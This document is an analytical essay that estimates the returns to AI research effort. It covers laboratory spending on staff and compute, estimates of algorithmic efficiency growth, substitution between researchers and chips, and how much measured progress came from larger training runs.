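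Anthropic's accounts give a rough idea of how much rising cost per employee adds to spending. Its personnel costs grew faster than its headcount, making the average employee about 1.3 times as expensive within a year. On a logarithmic scale, this increase accounted for a fifth of the growth in personnel costs, and hiring accounted for the rest. These figures cover the whole company, and the increase was probably larger for the small number of researchers who are most in demand. Stock awards also make the increase harder to interpret, because Anthropic's accounts record a higher cost for them when its shares are worth more.

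### Cheaper chips, dearer chips

A dollar usually buys more compute over time, but less of researchers' time as their pay rises. Todd assumes that compute per dollar grows 30 percent a year, which matches the historical rate given by Epoch AI.

This effect can be large. In 2025, OpenAI's compute bill rose from about $5.8 billion to $16 billion, or 2.8x, while by Epoch's estimate its chips went from the equivalent of 400,000 Nvidia H100 processors to 1.7 million, a little over 4x. OpenAI apparently paid about a third less for each unit of computing power. The fall in price may have been smaller, because Epoch derived the chip counts from the electricity capacity of OpenAI's data centres and rated the chips by their peak speed, which chips seldom reach in real work.

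When most of a budget goes to compute, falling chip prices can cancel out rising pay. If the laboratory in the example also spent $1.5 billion on compute in the first year and $4.5 billion in the second, its total budget would triple from $2 billion to $6 billion. The table combines the growth of the two inputs, weighted by their shares of the first year's budget, a quarter for staff and three-quarters for compute.

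| Price of compute | Growth in researchers | Growth in compute | Growth in effort | Growth in spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each dollar buys 30 percent more | 1.5x | 3.9x | 3.1x | 3x |
| No change | 1.5x | 3x | 2.5x | 3x |
| Rises by 30 percent | 1.5x | 2.3x | 2.1x | 3x |

In the first row, spending is an almost perfect measure of effort, even though pay doubled. In the other two rows, it overstates effort. When staff make up 15 percent or less of a lab's budget, as at Anthropic, the price of compute matters far more than researchers' pay.

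The third row fairly describes part of the market in 2026. According to Epoch AI, the price of an hour on an AI chip rose about 30 percent in the first months of the year as OpenAI and Anthropic competed for supply. Companies with long contracts at older prices avoided the increase on most of their compute but paid it on any they added at short notice.

Anthropic spent $5 billion on short-term compute in the third quarter, about half of its compute bill. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) quotes the company as saying that this compute "currently costs significantly more" than comparable compute under its multi-year contracts. Anthropic did not disclose the premium. If it was 50 percent, the $5 billion bought what $3.3 billion would have bought under a long contract, and Anthropic's compute grew about 1.5x from the second quarter to the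 third while its bill grew 1.8x. If the premium was 100 percent, compute grew about 1.35x. Both calculations assume that Anthropic bought no short-term compute in the second quarter, so they probably overstate the gap between bill growth and compute growth somewhat.

Part of the acceleration in spending in 2026 therefore came from higher prices, which may fall again. Nolan reports that Anthropic expects to replace short-term compute with cheaper capacity of its own as it comes online. Its spending could then level off for a while without any reduction in research.

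If a funding plateau stopped laboratories from outbidding one another, pay and chip rents would probably fall, and a given cut in spending would remove less research than it seems to. Researchers who now earn several million dollars a year might work nearly as hard for one million, since few other employers would offer them more. Chip owners would rather rent at a lower price than leave their machines idle. Long contracts would delay the savings, because a laboratory that has locked in its compute for years would keep paying the old price.

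## How much progress has extra research effort bought?

Research effort at AI laboratories has roughly tripled each year, while the compute needed to train a model of a given ability has fallen by about two-thirds a year. On those round figures, efficiency doubled once for each doubling of research effort. Economists call the number of efficiency doublings per doubling of effort the returns to research, or r. Here r is 1, as it was for the toy laboratory that kept doubling its staff. Other defensible figures give values of r from about 0.6 to more than 3.

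### The Jones model

Jones built his 1995 model to explain the productivity of a whole economy. For AI it becomes:

dA/dt = θ × R^λ × A^(1−β)

A is algorithmic efficiency, and dA/dt is how fast it rises. R is research effort at a given moment, and θ is a constant that sets the overall pace.

The exponent λ measures how much progress speeds up when more people and chips work at the same time. If λ is 1, doubling the effort makes progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.5, it makes progress only 1.4 times as fast, perhaps because teams duplicate one another's experiments. The exponent β describes how quickly improvements get harder to find. If β is 0, a given amount of effort always produces the same percentage gain. If β is 1, the gain halves each time efficiency doubles.

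Dividing both sides of the equation by A gives the growth rate of efficiency, g_A, as a natural logarithm:

g_A = θ × R^λ × A^(−β)

Rising effort increases this growth rate, and rising efficiency reduces it. The rate stays constant only if the two effects cancel out, which happens when λ times the growth rate of effort (g_R) equals β times the growth rate of efficiency. Rearranging gives the formula behind most estimates:

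r = λ/β = g_A / g_R

A researcher can therefore estimate r from the growth rates of effort and efficiency alone, without knowing λ or β. If effort and efficiency both triple every year, r is 1. If effort triples and efficiency rises only 1.7x, r is about 0.5.

The formula holds once growth has settled to a steady rate, which it does in this model. If efficiency starts out growing faster than the formula's rate, the difficulty of finding improvements rises faster than research effort, so growth slows toward that rate. With λ at 1 and effort tripling every year, about two-thirds of the gap between the two rates closes within a year.

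Under steady growth, λ/β is also the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative effort doubles once. If effort stops growing, the two numbers can differ unless λ is 1, so forecasting the effect of a funding plateau requires at least rough separate estimates of λ and β.

### Why cost shares serve as weights

Research effort is a single number in the model, but laboratories buy several inputs that grow at different rates. Research effort's growth rate is a weighted average of theirs. The correct weight for each input is its elasticity, the percentage by which research effort rises when the laboratory gets 1 percent more of that input and nothing else changes. Nobody has good measurements of these elasticities, so researchers use each input's share of spending as its weight.

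A laboratory trying to get the most research out of its budget will move money between staff and chips until an extra dollar spent on either buys the same amount of research. Suppose it spends two-thirds of its budget on compute. One percent more compute then costs 0.67 percent of the budget, and because an extra dollar is equally productive wherever it is spent, it yields 0.67 percent more research. Compute's weight is therefore 0.67, the same as its share of spending.

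This assumes that 1 percent more of every input produces 1 percent more effort. Cunningham and colleagues point out that the assumption is harmless, because λ absorbs any advantage or disadvantage of scale.

Even if a laboratory misjudges what it needs, they note, its spending shares still show how much its managers think each input is worth. Shortages are a more practical problem. If a laboratory can't get as many chips as it wants at the going price, an extra chip is worth more to it than it costs, so compute's share of spending understates its true weight.

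### How fast has efficiency grown?

The most widely used estimate of algorithmic progress is 3x a year, from a 2024 study of language models by Anson Ho, a researcher at Epoch AI, and colleagues. In a February 2026 Epoch AI article, Ho raised his own estimate to around 10x a year, counting all stages of training, and gave an 80 percent probability to a range of 2x to 50x.

The table gives the main estimates Ho reviewed and one from Forethought. Forethought settled on a doubling every six months, a compromise between training efficiency doubling every eight months and the price of running a model of given quality halving every 3.6 months.

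| Estimate | Efficiency growth per year | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3x | 1.5x to 64x (95 percent) |
| Whitfill and colleagues, 2025 | 3x or 3.5x | 2x to 40x (95 percent) |
| Forethought, 2025 | 4x | – |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6x, 10x or 20x, depending on method | 2x to 400x across methods |
| Scher, 2025 | 16x | 2x to 200x (80 percent, around an overall guess of 20x) |
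| Ho, 2026 | 10x | 2x to 50x (80 percent) |

The second row has two figures because Ho lists the estimate by Whitfill and colleagues as 3x, while Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill, give it as 3.5x. The difference is negligible compared with the ranges.

Some of these researchers pick a level of capability, find the models that reached it, and measure how fast the training compute fell. Few models qualify at any one level, so a single unusual pair can distort the result. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with around a fifth of the training compute. Extrapolating from that pair alone would imply that efficiency grows about 240-million-fold in a year.

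Other researchers fit a statistical model of compute, capability and time to all the data at once, which uses more information but needs stronger assumptions. Ho's 2024 study assumed that every laboratory had equally good software at any given date, which is false. Whitfill has argued that this error could bias the result in either direction, and that algorithmic progress might be as little as one-ninth as fast as the study found.

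Most estimates largely leave out post-training, the later stage that teaches a model to follow instructions and reason, because labs publish little about how much compute it takes. This omission makes efficiency growth look too slow, since early reasoning models alone gave a gain of roughly 10x on some science and mathematics tests.

Tuning models to do well on public benchmarks makes algorithmic progress look faster than it is. So does distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one, because researchers usually count only the small model's compute. DistilBERT, a compressed version of the language model BERT, kept 97 percent of BERT's capabilities with 3 percent of its training compute, but someone had to train BERT first.

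Comparisons with a fixed target give lower figures than 10x. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b used the same training compute as GPT-3 but does much better on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many subjects. That works out to progress of 2x to 5x a year. Cunningham and colleagues report that the training needed to match GPT-2 at predicting text fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5x a year.

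Ho also sees a problem with his own figure of 10x a year. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so at that rate the later model would be nearly a million times more efficient, yet the two don't look very different as algorithms. He suspects that better data and larger training runs account for much of the gain.

The two rates may therefore describe different things. About 3x a year is a reasonable figure for pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. The 10x rate is a guess at progress from all sources, including data and post-training. Anyone who uses the higher rate to calculate r should also count the money and labour that went into the data.

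### The estimate for the laboratories

OpenAI's growth after it released ChatGPT in November 2022 provides a worked example. Its annual compute spending grew at a rate of about 1.3 in natural logarithms, or 3.7x a year, and its staff at about 0.85, or 2.3x. In 2024 it spent $700 million on salaries and $1 billion on research compute, so compute's share was 59 percent. Counting only research staff, but including their stock awards and a wider set of research costs, raises the share to about 75 percent. The middle of that range is 0.67. With efficiency growing 3x a year, or 1.1:

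r = 1.1 / (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) = 1.1 / 1.15 ≈ 0.95

The estimate of r depends much more on the assumed efficiency growth than on the weights. Raising the compute share from 59 to 75 percent lowers r only from 0.99 to 0.93. If efficiency grows 10x a year (2.3 in natural logarithms), r is about 2.0. At the ends of Ho's range, r is 0.6 for 2x and 3.4 for 50x.

Cunningham and colleagues take r to be roughly 1 for recent years. They assume that efficiency, staff and experimental compute all triple every year, so the weights on staff and compute don't affect the result. Their figure does not independently support 0.95, because both calculations use the 3x efficiency estimate from Ho's 2024 study. Cunningham and colleagues do use different inputs, namely faster staff growth and a count of the world's AI chips, which is growing about 3.3x a year.

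They also leave out research inference, arguing that it was probably still a small share of spending and that the efficiency estimate dates from 2024, before coding agents took off. The omission would matter for 2026. If research inference had a weight of 5 percent and grew 100-fold in a year, total effort would grow at 1.32 instead of 1.15, and r would fall from 0.95 to 0.83 unless efficiency also grew faster.

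The OpenAI example uses spending and total staff, but it should use computing power and number of researchers. The table corrects for both by applying the 30 percent annual gain in compute per dollar and assuming that research staff grew 1.5x a year, the low end of the likely range for Anthropic.

| Version of the calculation | Growth of effort | r at 3x a year | r at 10x a year |
|---|---|---|---|
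| Original figures | 1.15 | 0.95 | 2.0 |
| Cheaper compute each year | 1.33 | 0.83 | 1.7 |
| Slower growth in research staff | 1.00 | 1.09 | 2.3 |
| Both corrections | 1.18 | 0.93 | 2.0 |

The corrections happen to cancel almost exactly. Better data on laboratory inputs would help, but the estimate depends far more on whether efficiency grew 3x or 10x a year.

### Chess and other software

Other kinds of software have longer records. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) used them to estimate r in several fields. Its best data came from Stockfish, a free chess program that volunteers have improved steadily since 2013.

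Each new version of Stockfish has a measured gain in Elo, the rating system for chess players. More computing time also raises a program's Elo, so the researchers could convert each gain into the extra computing time that would have had the same effect. About 100 Elo points count as a doubling of efficiency. The researchers measured research effort by the number of tests per day on Fishtest, the platform where developers try out proposed changes.

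They then fitted the Jones model to the whole record by finding the values of λ and β that made the actual history most likely. The best fit had λ at 0.39 and β at 0.48, which gives an r of 0.83 with a standard error of 0.15, so an r of 1 is still quite possible.

Stockfish's efficiency grew 55 percent a year and its testing grew 23 percent. Dividing the first rate by the second, as in the OpenAI example, gives a ratio of 2.4, almost three times the fitted value.

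This may be because, with the fitted λ of 0.39 and effort growing only 23 percent a year, a departure from steady growth takes nearly eight years to halve, and the record covers only about eleven. Stockfish probably began with a burst of easy improvements that still inflates the average. The jump in 2020, when developers added a small neural network to judge positions, was another departure from steady growth.

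Estimates for AI laboratories should be less prone to this error because the laboratories' inputs grow much faster. With λ at 0.39 and effort growing at a rate of 1.15 a year, a departure from steady growth halves in about a year and a half. But a simple ratio is still reliable only after growth has had time to settle. If efficiency growth sped up when reasoning models arrived, the ratio would understate r, just as it overstates r when progress is slowing.

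For four other kinds of software, the researchers had only an average rate of progress over many years. They started with a range of values for r from about 0.03 to 37 and used the one observation in each field to narrow it. They measured effort by the number of people who had published papers on the subject.

| Field | Period | Efficiency doubled every | r (median) | 90 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
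| Computer vision | 2012–2022 | 9 months | 1.44 | 0.82 to 2.42 |
| Reinforcement learning on Atari games | 2015–2019 | 11 months | 1.58 | 0.46 to 3.67 |
| SAT solvers, which test whether logical conditions can all hold | 1997–2018 | 2 years | 3.54 | 1.28 to 6.90 |
| Linear programming, which finds the best plan under constraints | 1998–2018 | 6.3 years | 1.08 | 0.25 to 3.10 |

SAT solvers improved far more slowly than computer vision, but they have the highest r in the table because their number of authors grew by only about 8 percent a year, compared with nearly 90 percent for vision. The evidence for the two-year doubling time is weak. Erdil and his co-authors derived it from a remark in another paper's abstract that better algorithms had mattered at least as much as better hardware, and from the rule that chips double in performance every two years.

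Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, a shorter account of the same work, puts more weight on chess than on the other four fields because the chess data are better. That seems right, since a single observation can't show whether the Jones model fits a field at all, and the reinforcement-learning figure measures how much practice a system needs, not training compute.

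For language models, Forethought reports a preliminary Epoch analysis in which r was at least as high as for computer vision. Forethought's own best guess for AI software is between 1 and 4. The upper end reflects two adjustments. Gains from post-training and from running models faster multiply the gains from training, which might double r, and entirely new capabilities might double it again. These adjustments count the extra output but not the research effort that produced it, so the upper end looks too high. Forethought lowers the range to 0.5–2 if the stock of chips stops growing.

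### Chips and the wider economy

The best-known study of research returns is "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" (2020), by the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb. They found that steady progress in industries from agriculture to semiconductors needed ever more research. They put r at about 0.32 for the American economy as a whole, and Erdil and his co-authors estimated 0.25 from the same data.

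Semiconductors are the closest comparison for AI because chips have also improved exponentially for decades. Tom Davidson, who co-wrote the Forethought report, earlier estimated that r was about 7 for computing hardware and about 5 for the graphics processors used in AI between 2006 and 2022, though the report warns that both may be somewhat high. At an r of 7, research effort has to grow only 5 percent a year for chip performance to keep doubling every two years, even though the research gets harder.

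The r values of 7 for chips and 0.3 for the economy can't be used to compare how good the researchers are, because r depends on how progress is measured. Doubling computing power per dollar is a much smaller achievement than doubling everything an economy produces from given labour and capital. Even so, the chip industry shows that a technology can improve very fast for decades while its research inputs grow slowly. AI laboratories have needed much faster growth in research effort for their gains, at least if r is near 1.

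Alexey Guzey and colleagues argued in 2021 that the findings of Bloom and his co-authors change under other reasonable measures of research effort, and they made this case most strongly for semiconductors. Bloom and his co-authors had also wanted to include the falling price of light, but gave up because generators, fluorescent bulbs and LEDs all contributed and they could not work out which research to count.

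### Errors in measuring research effort

AI has the same difficulty, because OpenAI's own inputs leave out research done elsewhere, some of which it uses. For example, the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, relies on "residual connections", an idea that came largely from computer vision. Counting the slower-growing research at universities would lower the measured growth of effort and raise r. If outside research were given half the weight and grew 1.35x a year, r would rise from 0.95 to 1.5.

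Half is probably too much. Methods that universities test on small models often fail at the scale leading laboratories use, so outside research is less useful to those laboratories.

Counting authors has the opposite fault, because it leaves out experimental compute. In computer vision, the number of authors grew about 1.9x a year. If experimental compute grew 4x a year over the same period, slightly slower than compute for leading training runs, and deserved half the weight, the simple ratio for vision would fall from 1.45 to 0.9.

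The estimate of r also depends on how the field is defined. Erdil and his co-authors counted only researchers whose vision papers involved deep learning, a small group in 2012 that then grew very quickly. A broader count of vision researchers would probably have grown more slowly and given a higher r.

Counting gains from larger training runs as gains from research makes r look too high. If half of the measured 3x annual gain came from running older inventions at greater scale, r for OpenAI would be 0.48.

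### When everything grows at once

A more basic difficulty is that staff, chips, data and efficiency have all grown roughly exponentially since 2022, so comparing the growth of almost any input with that of efficiency gives a plausible ratio. Dividing the growth rates would give an r of about 1 even if research effort had no influence on progress.

The same problem affects the data on the American economy. The number of researchers and the level of productivity rose together between 1948 and 2014, with a correlation of 0.974. The paper calculates that, as a result, the 67 years of data provide about as much information on λ and β separately as three independent observations would. Its estimates could not rule out a λ of zero, which would mean that adding researchers made no difference.

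The chess data did better here because the amount of testing varied independently of the program's strength. A version of the model in which testing had no effect fitted the data clearly worse (p ≈ 0.004). At the fitted value of λ, doubling the number of tests a day made Stockfish improve about 31 percent faster. This result could still mislead, since volunteers may have run more tests when improvements looked likely.

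AI investors may do the same with their money. To separate cause from effect, Cunningham and colleagues suggest that labs give randomly chosen teams more researchers or more compute and see how their progress changes. Since that is expensive, they also propose asking research managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice the staff, twice the compute or both.

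## Is progress limited by researchers, by compute or by scale?

A funding plateau could stop growth in a laboratory's research staff, its experimental compute or its largest training runs. How much this would slow algorithmic progress depends on which of these has been raising efficiency. If it was mostly the researchers, a laboratory with a fixed stock of chips could keep improving efficiency by hiring, since staff now take up a small part of its research budget. If it was mostly the experiments, many of the new hires would have to wait for chips. If much of the measured progress came from training at ever larger scale, efficiency gains would slow as soon as training runs stopped growing, even if the laboratory protected its research from cuts.

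### When only one input grows

The simplest way to combine people and chips is the Cobb-Douglas function, which economists have used for almost a century:

R = K^ε × L^(1−ε)

R is research effort, K is experimental compute, L is the number of researchers and ε is the weight of compute. With a weight of 0.67, doubling compute raises research effort by 59 percent, while doubling the number of researchers raises it by 26 percent. More of either input always helps, but replacing one with the other is expensive.

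*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) estimates r at about 0.95 for OpenAI when staff and compute grow together. If compute stays fixed, doubling the number of researchers counts as only a third of a doubling of effort, so r falls by two-thirds, to about 0.32. Each doubling of staff would then come with a 25 percent rise in efficiency, compared with 93 percent when both staff and compute double.

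The answer depends heavily on the weight given to compute, which Ho and Whitfill took from OpenAI's spending. In *I put roughly 50% probability on feasibility of software-only singularity*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt instead used poll questions and some guesswork to estimate that researchers with a tenth of their compute would work about 2.5 times slower once they had adapted. That gives compute a weight of 0.4, because 10 to the power of 0.4 is about 2.5.

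The table applies both weights to OpenAI's growth rates of 3.7x a year for compute and 2.3x for staff. It assumes that efficiency now grows 3x a year and gives the rate at which this growth would eventually settle.

| Weight of compute | Both inputs keep growing | Compute frozen, hiring continues | Hiring frozen, compute keeps growing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.67 (Ho and Whitfill) | 3x | 1.3x | 2.3x |
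| 0.4 (Greenblatt) | 3x | 1.7x | 1.7x |

With the higher weight, a freeze on compute slows progress far more than a freeze on hiring. To make up for frozen compute by hiring alone, OpenAI would have to expand its research staff about 33-fold every year. With Greenblatt's weight, it would have to expand 5.6-fold a year, which is still twice as fast as Anthropic has grown.

Moving money from chips to people would not help much either. Suppose a laboratory spends 90 percent of its research budget on compute and 10 percent on staff, and these shares are the correct weights for the two inputs to research. If it doubles its staff by cutting a ninth of its compute, its research effort falls by about 4 percent, because the weights assume that the laboratory already spends each dollar where it buys the most research. Under a flat budget, hiring could make up for missing compute only if researchers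 became cheaper, as they might when laboratories stop outbidding one another, or if laboratories have misjudged the best mix of staff and compute.

### A ceiling on what researchers can add

In a Cobb-Douglas function, the tenth doubling of researchers helps as much as the first. That seems doubtful if the extra people have no chips on which to test their ideas. The constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) function allows for this:

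R = [αK^ρ + (1−α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here α is the weight of compute, and ρ (rho) measures how easily researchers and compute can replace each other. At a ρ of 1, a laboratory could do without compute entirely if it hired enough researchers. At 0, the formula becomes Cobb-Douglas. Below 0, a shortage of either input limits what the other can do. At a very low ρ, they combine like bicycle frames and wheels, where extra frames are worthless without more wheels.

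Economists often express this as an elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which equals 1/(1−ρ). Inputs are substitutes when σ is above 1 and complements when it is below 1.

When ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks towards zero as the number of researchers rises, so research effort can't exceed the level that the compute term sets. If compute is fixed at 1, α is 0.5 and ρ is −0.2, that ceiling is 0.5 to the power of −5, or 32 times today's effort.

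Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calculates that, with compute fixed, an unlimited supply of researchers would speed up progress at most about 30-fold if ρ is −0.2 and about 6-fold if ρ is −0.4. The table adds results for smaller increases in researcher numbers, with the same α.

| Researchers, compared with today | Speed of progress, ρ = 0 | ρ = −0.2 | ρ = −0.4 |
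|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times as many | 3.2x | 2.8x | 2.4x |
| 100 times as many | 10x | 6.0x | 3.9x |
| Unlimited | No ceiling | 32x | 5.7x |

For a company that hires human beings, the weight of compute matters more than ρ. Tenfold growth in staff, which would take Anthropic more than two years at its recent pace, yields between 2.4x and 3.2x across the whole range of ρ. If compute has a weight of 0.67 instead of 0.5, ten times as many researchers yield only 2.1x even in the Cobb-Douglas case, and the two ceilings fall from 32x and 5.7x to about 7x and 3x. The value of ρ becomes decisive only for labour that a laboratory can multiply by thousands, such as AI systems that do research.

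### Estimates borrowed from factories

The usual evidence that ρ is well below zero comes from manufacturing. The economists Ezra Oberfield and Devesh Raval estimated that σ between labour and capital in American factories is about 0.7, or a ρ of about −0.4. Epoch AI used this figure to argue that a shortage of compute would soon halt an acceleration driven by software alone. *Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026), a study of AI and labour markets in developing countries, gives a range of 0.5 to 0.7 for σ, but cautions that this applies to ordinary capital and not AI.

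Forethought doubts that we can learn much about AI research from such figures. In factory data, the ratio of workers to machines typically varies about twofold, so forecasting the effect of a hundredfold change takes the formula far beyond the range economists have tested. The data also measure the effect of adding workers, not of hiring better ones. In a survey of eight AI researchers that Forethought cites, the median guess was that AI progress would be six times faster if every researcher at a laboratory were as good as its best one. A laboratory that recruits more carefully might therefore get more from a fixed stock of chips than the table suggests, though few laboratories can hire only the best.

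Economists also tend to find higher values of ρ over longer periods, perhaps because firms learn to reorganise their work around whichever input is abundant. Forethought expects AI systems doing research to reorganise this way within days or weeks. Human organisations usually take years, so this argument is less reassuring for a laboratory whose compute stops growing next year.

The best argument that progress could continue on a fixed stock of chips is that better algorithms would let those chips run more experiments every year. When algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many tests at a given level of model ability. Sceptics answer that the useful experiments are those close in size to the largest training runs, and that better algorithms don't make these more numerous because laboratories use the saved compute to train more capable models.

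Forethought replies that training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the number of near-frontier experiments has fallen over the past ten years. Yet algorithmic progress has not slowed. From all this evidence, Forethought estimates that ρ is most likely between −0.2 and 0, but accepts that it could be lower.

### Four laboratories, two answers

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, made a first attempt to measure σ inside AI laboratories. They collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, for a total of 27 observations, each covering one company in one year.

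Their method relies on prices. When researchers become more expensive relative to compute, a laboratory that can easily replace people with chips will shift heavily towards chips. A laboratory that needs the two in fixed proportions will hardly change its mix. The relation is:

ln(K/L) = σ × ln(w/p) + constant

Here w is pay and p is the price of compute. If σ is 2, a 1 percent rise in pay relative to the price of compute goes with a 2 percent rise in compute per employee.

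Whitfill and Wu first measured K as plain computing power and estimated σ at 2.58, which made researchers and chips look like good substitutes. The estimate was high because chips became much cheaper relative to researchers, and the laboratories increased their compute per employee by an even larger factor than the fall in relative price.

They then measured K as the number of near-frontier experiments a laboratory can run, which is its research compute divided by the compute it uses for training. This gave a σ of −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that people and experiments work only in fixed proportions. The result reversed because near-frontier experiments became more expensive over these years, as training runs grew faster than chips got cheaper. Laboratories spent a growing share of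 their money on these experiments while the price rose, as one would expect of an input they couldn't do without.

They repeated both calculations on parts of the data and with a different way of pricing compute.

| Data | σ, plain compute | σ, near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All 27 observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
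| Different compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |

Whitfill and Wu call these results qualitatively similar, which overstates how well the middle column agrees with the others. With the different compute prices, σ falls below 1, which would make researchers and compute complements, but it is only about one standard error from the Cobb-Douglas case. The estimate for 2020 onwards is too imprecise to rule out Cobb-Douglas either. The evidence that chips can easily replace people therefore depends on how one calculates the price of a chip.

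The right-hand column is steadier because of a doubtful assumption. Nobody publishes a history of research compute, so Whitfill and Wu assumed it was always a third of training compute, a ratio The Information had reported for OpenAI in 2024. They warn that this could make the second estimate badly wrong, because it holds the number of near-frontier experiments constant. The assumption also puts training compute on both sides of the equation, so the close fit (98 percent of the variation explained) is partly automatic. Taken literally, the result implies that laboratories gained very little from a decade of hiring, since the number of experiments their new staff could run never rose.

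They do give one reason to distrust the first version more. If plain compute were the right measure, adding the size of training runs to the equation should not have changed σ, but σ fell from 2.58 to about zero.

Whitfill and Wu decline to say which version is correct. A year later, Cunningham and colleagues, who include both of them, described the findings as inconclusive. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cites Whitfill and Wu's work only to support the possibility that experimental compute is a strong complement to research labour, and leaves modelling compute's role in experiments to future research.

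### What prices can't show

Better data might not settle the matter, because researchers' pay and chip prices may be a poor guide to how well researchers and compute can replace each other. The method assumes that laboratories pick the cheapest mix of the two at current prices, as does the use of spending shares as weights, but a shortage of chips prevents them from doing so. Nvidia's dominance of the market for AI chips also makes it less likely that rental prices match what laboratories pay.

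The pay data have a different problem. If researchers become more productive because they have learned to run more experiments at once, a laboratory will both pay them more and give them more compute. Pay and compute per employee would then rise together, as if the laboratory were replacing expensive people with cheap chips, even though it wasn't. Whitfill and Wu tried to correct for this by using local wages for skilled workers instead of the laboratories' own pay. The results were about the same, although local wages predicted relative prices only weakly in the version with near-frontier experiments.

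Chips also got cheaper at the same time as training runs got larger at all four companies between 2014 and 2024, so it is hard to separate the two effects. The laboratories' current behavior may be as informative. They bid up both researchers' pay and chip rental prices in 2026, so neither an extra researcher nor an extra chip can be close to worthless to them. This is hard to reconcile with the view that research needs researchers and compute in strictly fixed proportions, because one of the two would then usually be in surplus.

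### Small tests that fail at scale

Researchers know from their own work that small experiments don't always predict what will work at large scale. Alex Paino, who helped to pre-train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has said that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale", as Ho quotes in his Epoch AI article on software progress. Ho adds that reasoning training would plausibly have been a waste of time on a model as small as GPT-2, although it became very important for models the size of GPT-4 and GPT-5. Someone might have had the idea early, tested it fairly on a small model and dropped it.

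Josephson's guest article for Epoch AI, *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, treats this as a crux of the debate about software-driven acceleration. If improvements found on small models carry over to large ones, a laboratory with many researchers and few chips can keep finding them. If the most important improvements show their value only at large scale, the number of large experiments limits the rate of progress.

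A funding plateau would cap research budgets, but it would also stop the largest training runs from growing. Near-frontier experiments would then stop getting more expensive, and a flat research budget would buy slightly more of them each year as chips improve. The shortage of experiments might therefore be less severe than it was during the boom. If most of the progress came from the large training runs themselves, the end of their growth would be the larger loss.

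### Did larger training runs do the work?

Ho and colleagues found that pre-training became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to work out which individual inventions could add up to that gain.

In one study, researchers trained small Transformers and swapped out one component at a time, such as the optimiser (the rule for adjusting a model's numbers) or the method for tracking word order. They then measured how much more compute the altered model needed to predict text equally well. Most changes reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of 2. The gains also overlapped. Multiplying the separate gains, including the one from switching to the Transformer itself, gives a 21.7x improvement in training efficiency, but the measured combined gain was 7.9x.

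Next they compared three designs across a range of sizes: a modern Transformer, a Transformer without most of the improvements made since 2017, and an LSTM, the type of network that dominated language modelling before the Transformer. The Transformers had between 1.6 million and 29 million parameters (adjustable numbers), while GPT-3 has 175 billion. The final set of experiments took three days on eight graphics processors.

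For each design, they fitted a curve of error against training compute, excluding error that no model could remove. A tenfold increase in compute cut the removable error by about 19 percent for the modern Transformer and 14 percent for the LSTM. The old and new Transformers improved at almost the same rate.

The 5-point difference compounds as training compute grows. On the fitted curves, the Transformer's efficiency advantage grows about 2.4-fold each time its training compute grows tenfold. This makes the innovation scale-dependent, meaning it saves a larger multiple of compute in a larger training run. Most of the other changes saved about the same multiple at every size.

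Gundlach and colleagues identified another scale-dependent change, this one by calculation. In 2020 researchers at OpenAI recommended putting most of any extra compute into larger models and relatively little into more training text. In 2022 DeepMind's work on a model called Chinchilla showed that the two should grow equally. This correction hardly matters for small models but improves compute efficiency several-fold for large ones.

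They then extended the curves to the compute of a typical notable model in 2023, about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP (arithmetic operations). At that size, switching from the LSTM to the Transformer gives a 352x gain, the Chinchilla correction 3.7x and all the other changes 2.6x, for a total of about 3,360x. The two scale-dependent changes, the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction, account for 88 percent of the total on a logarithmic scale.

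That 88 percent overstates the share of the gain that depended on larger training runs, because the Transformer also beats the LSTM at small sizes. By their estimate, the same inventions would make training only about 20 times more efficient at 10^16 FLOP. On a logarithmic scale, this is 37 percent of the full gain, so the other 63 percent appeared only because developers trained with far more compute.

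### How far to trust the extrapolation

The LSTM experiments stopped at roughly 10^17 FLOP, so the 2023 estimate extrapolates to about 100,000 times the compute of the largest test. Gundlach and colleagues tested how much this matters by making the gap between the two slopes 25 percent wider or narrower while keeping the curves fixed to the measured result at 10^16 FLOP. The total gain ranged from 485x to 35,860x. Scale-dependent changes accounted for the largest share in every case, but the size of the total is close to a guess.

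The comparison may also be unfair to the LSTM. Researchers spent years learning how to scale up Transformers but put much less work into scaling LSTMs, so better settings could narrow the gap. Ho, commenting on an earlier version of the work, called the extrapolation heroic. He also reported that the experiments were small because the project was short of compute.

One error is probably in the opposite direction. Gundlach and colleagues used a constant 2x gain, taken from other studies, for mixture-of-experts, a design in which only part of the model processes each word. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites later studies in which that gain rises with scale and reaches 7x or even 20x.

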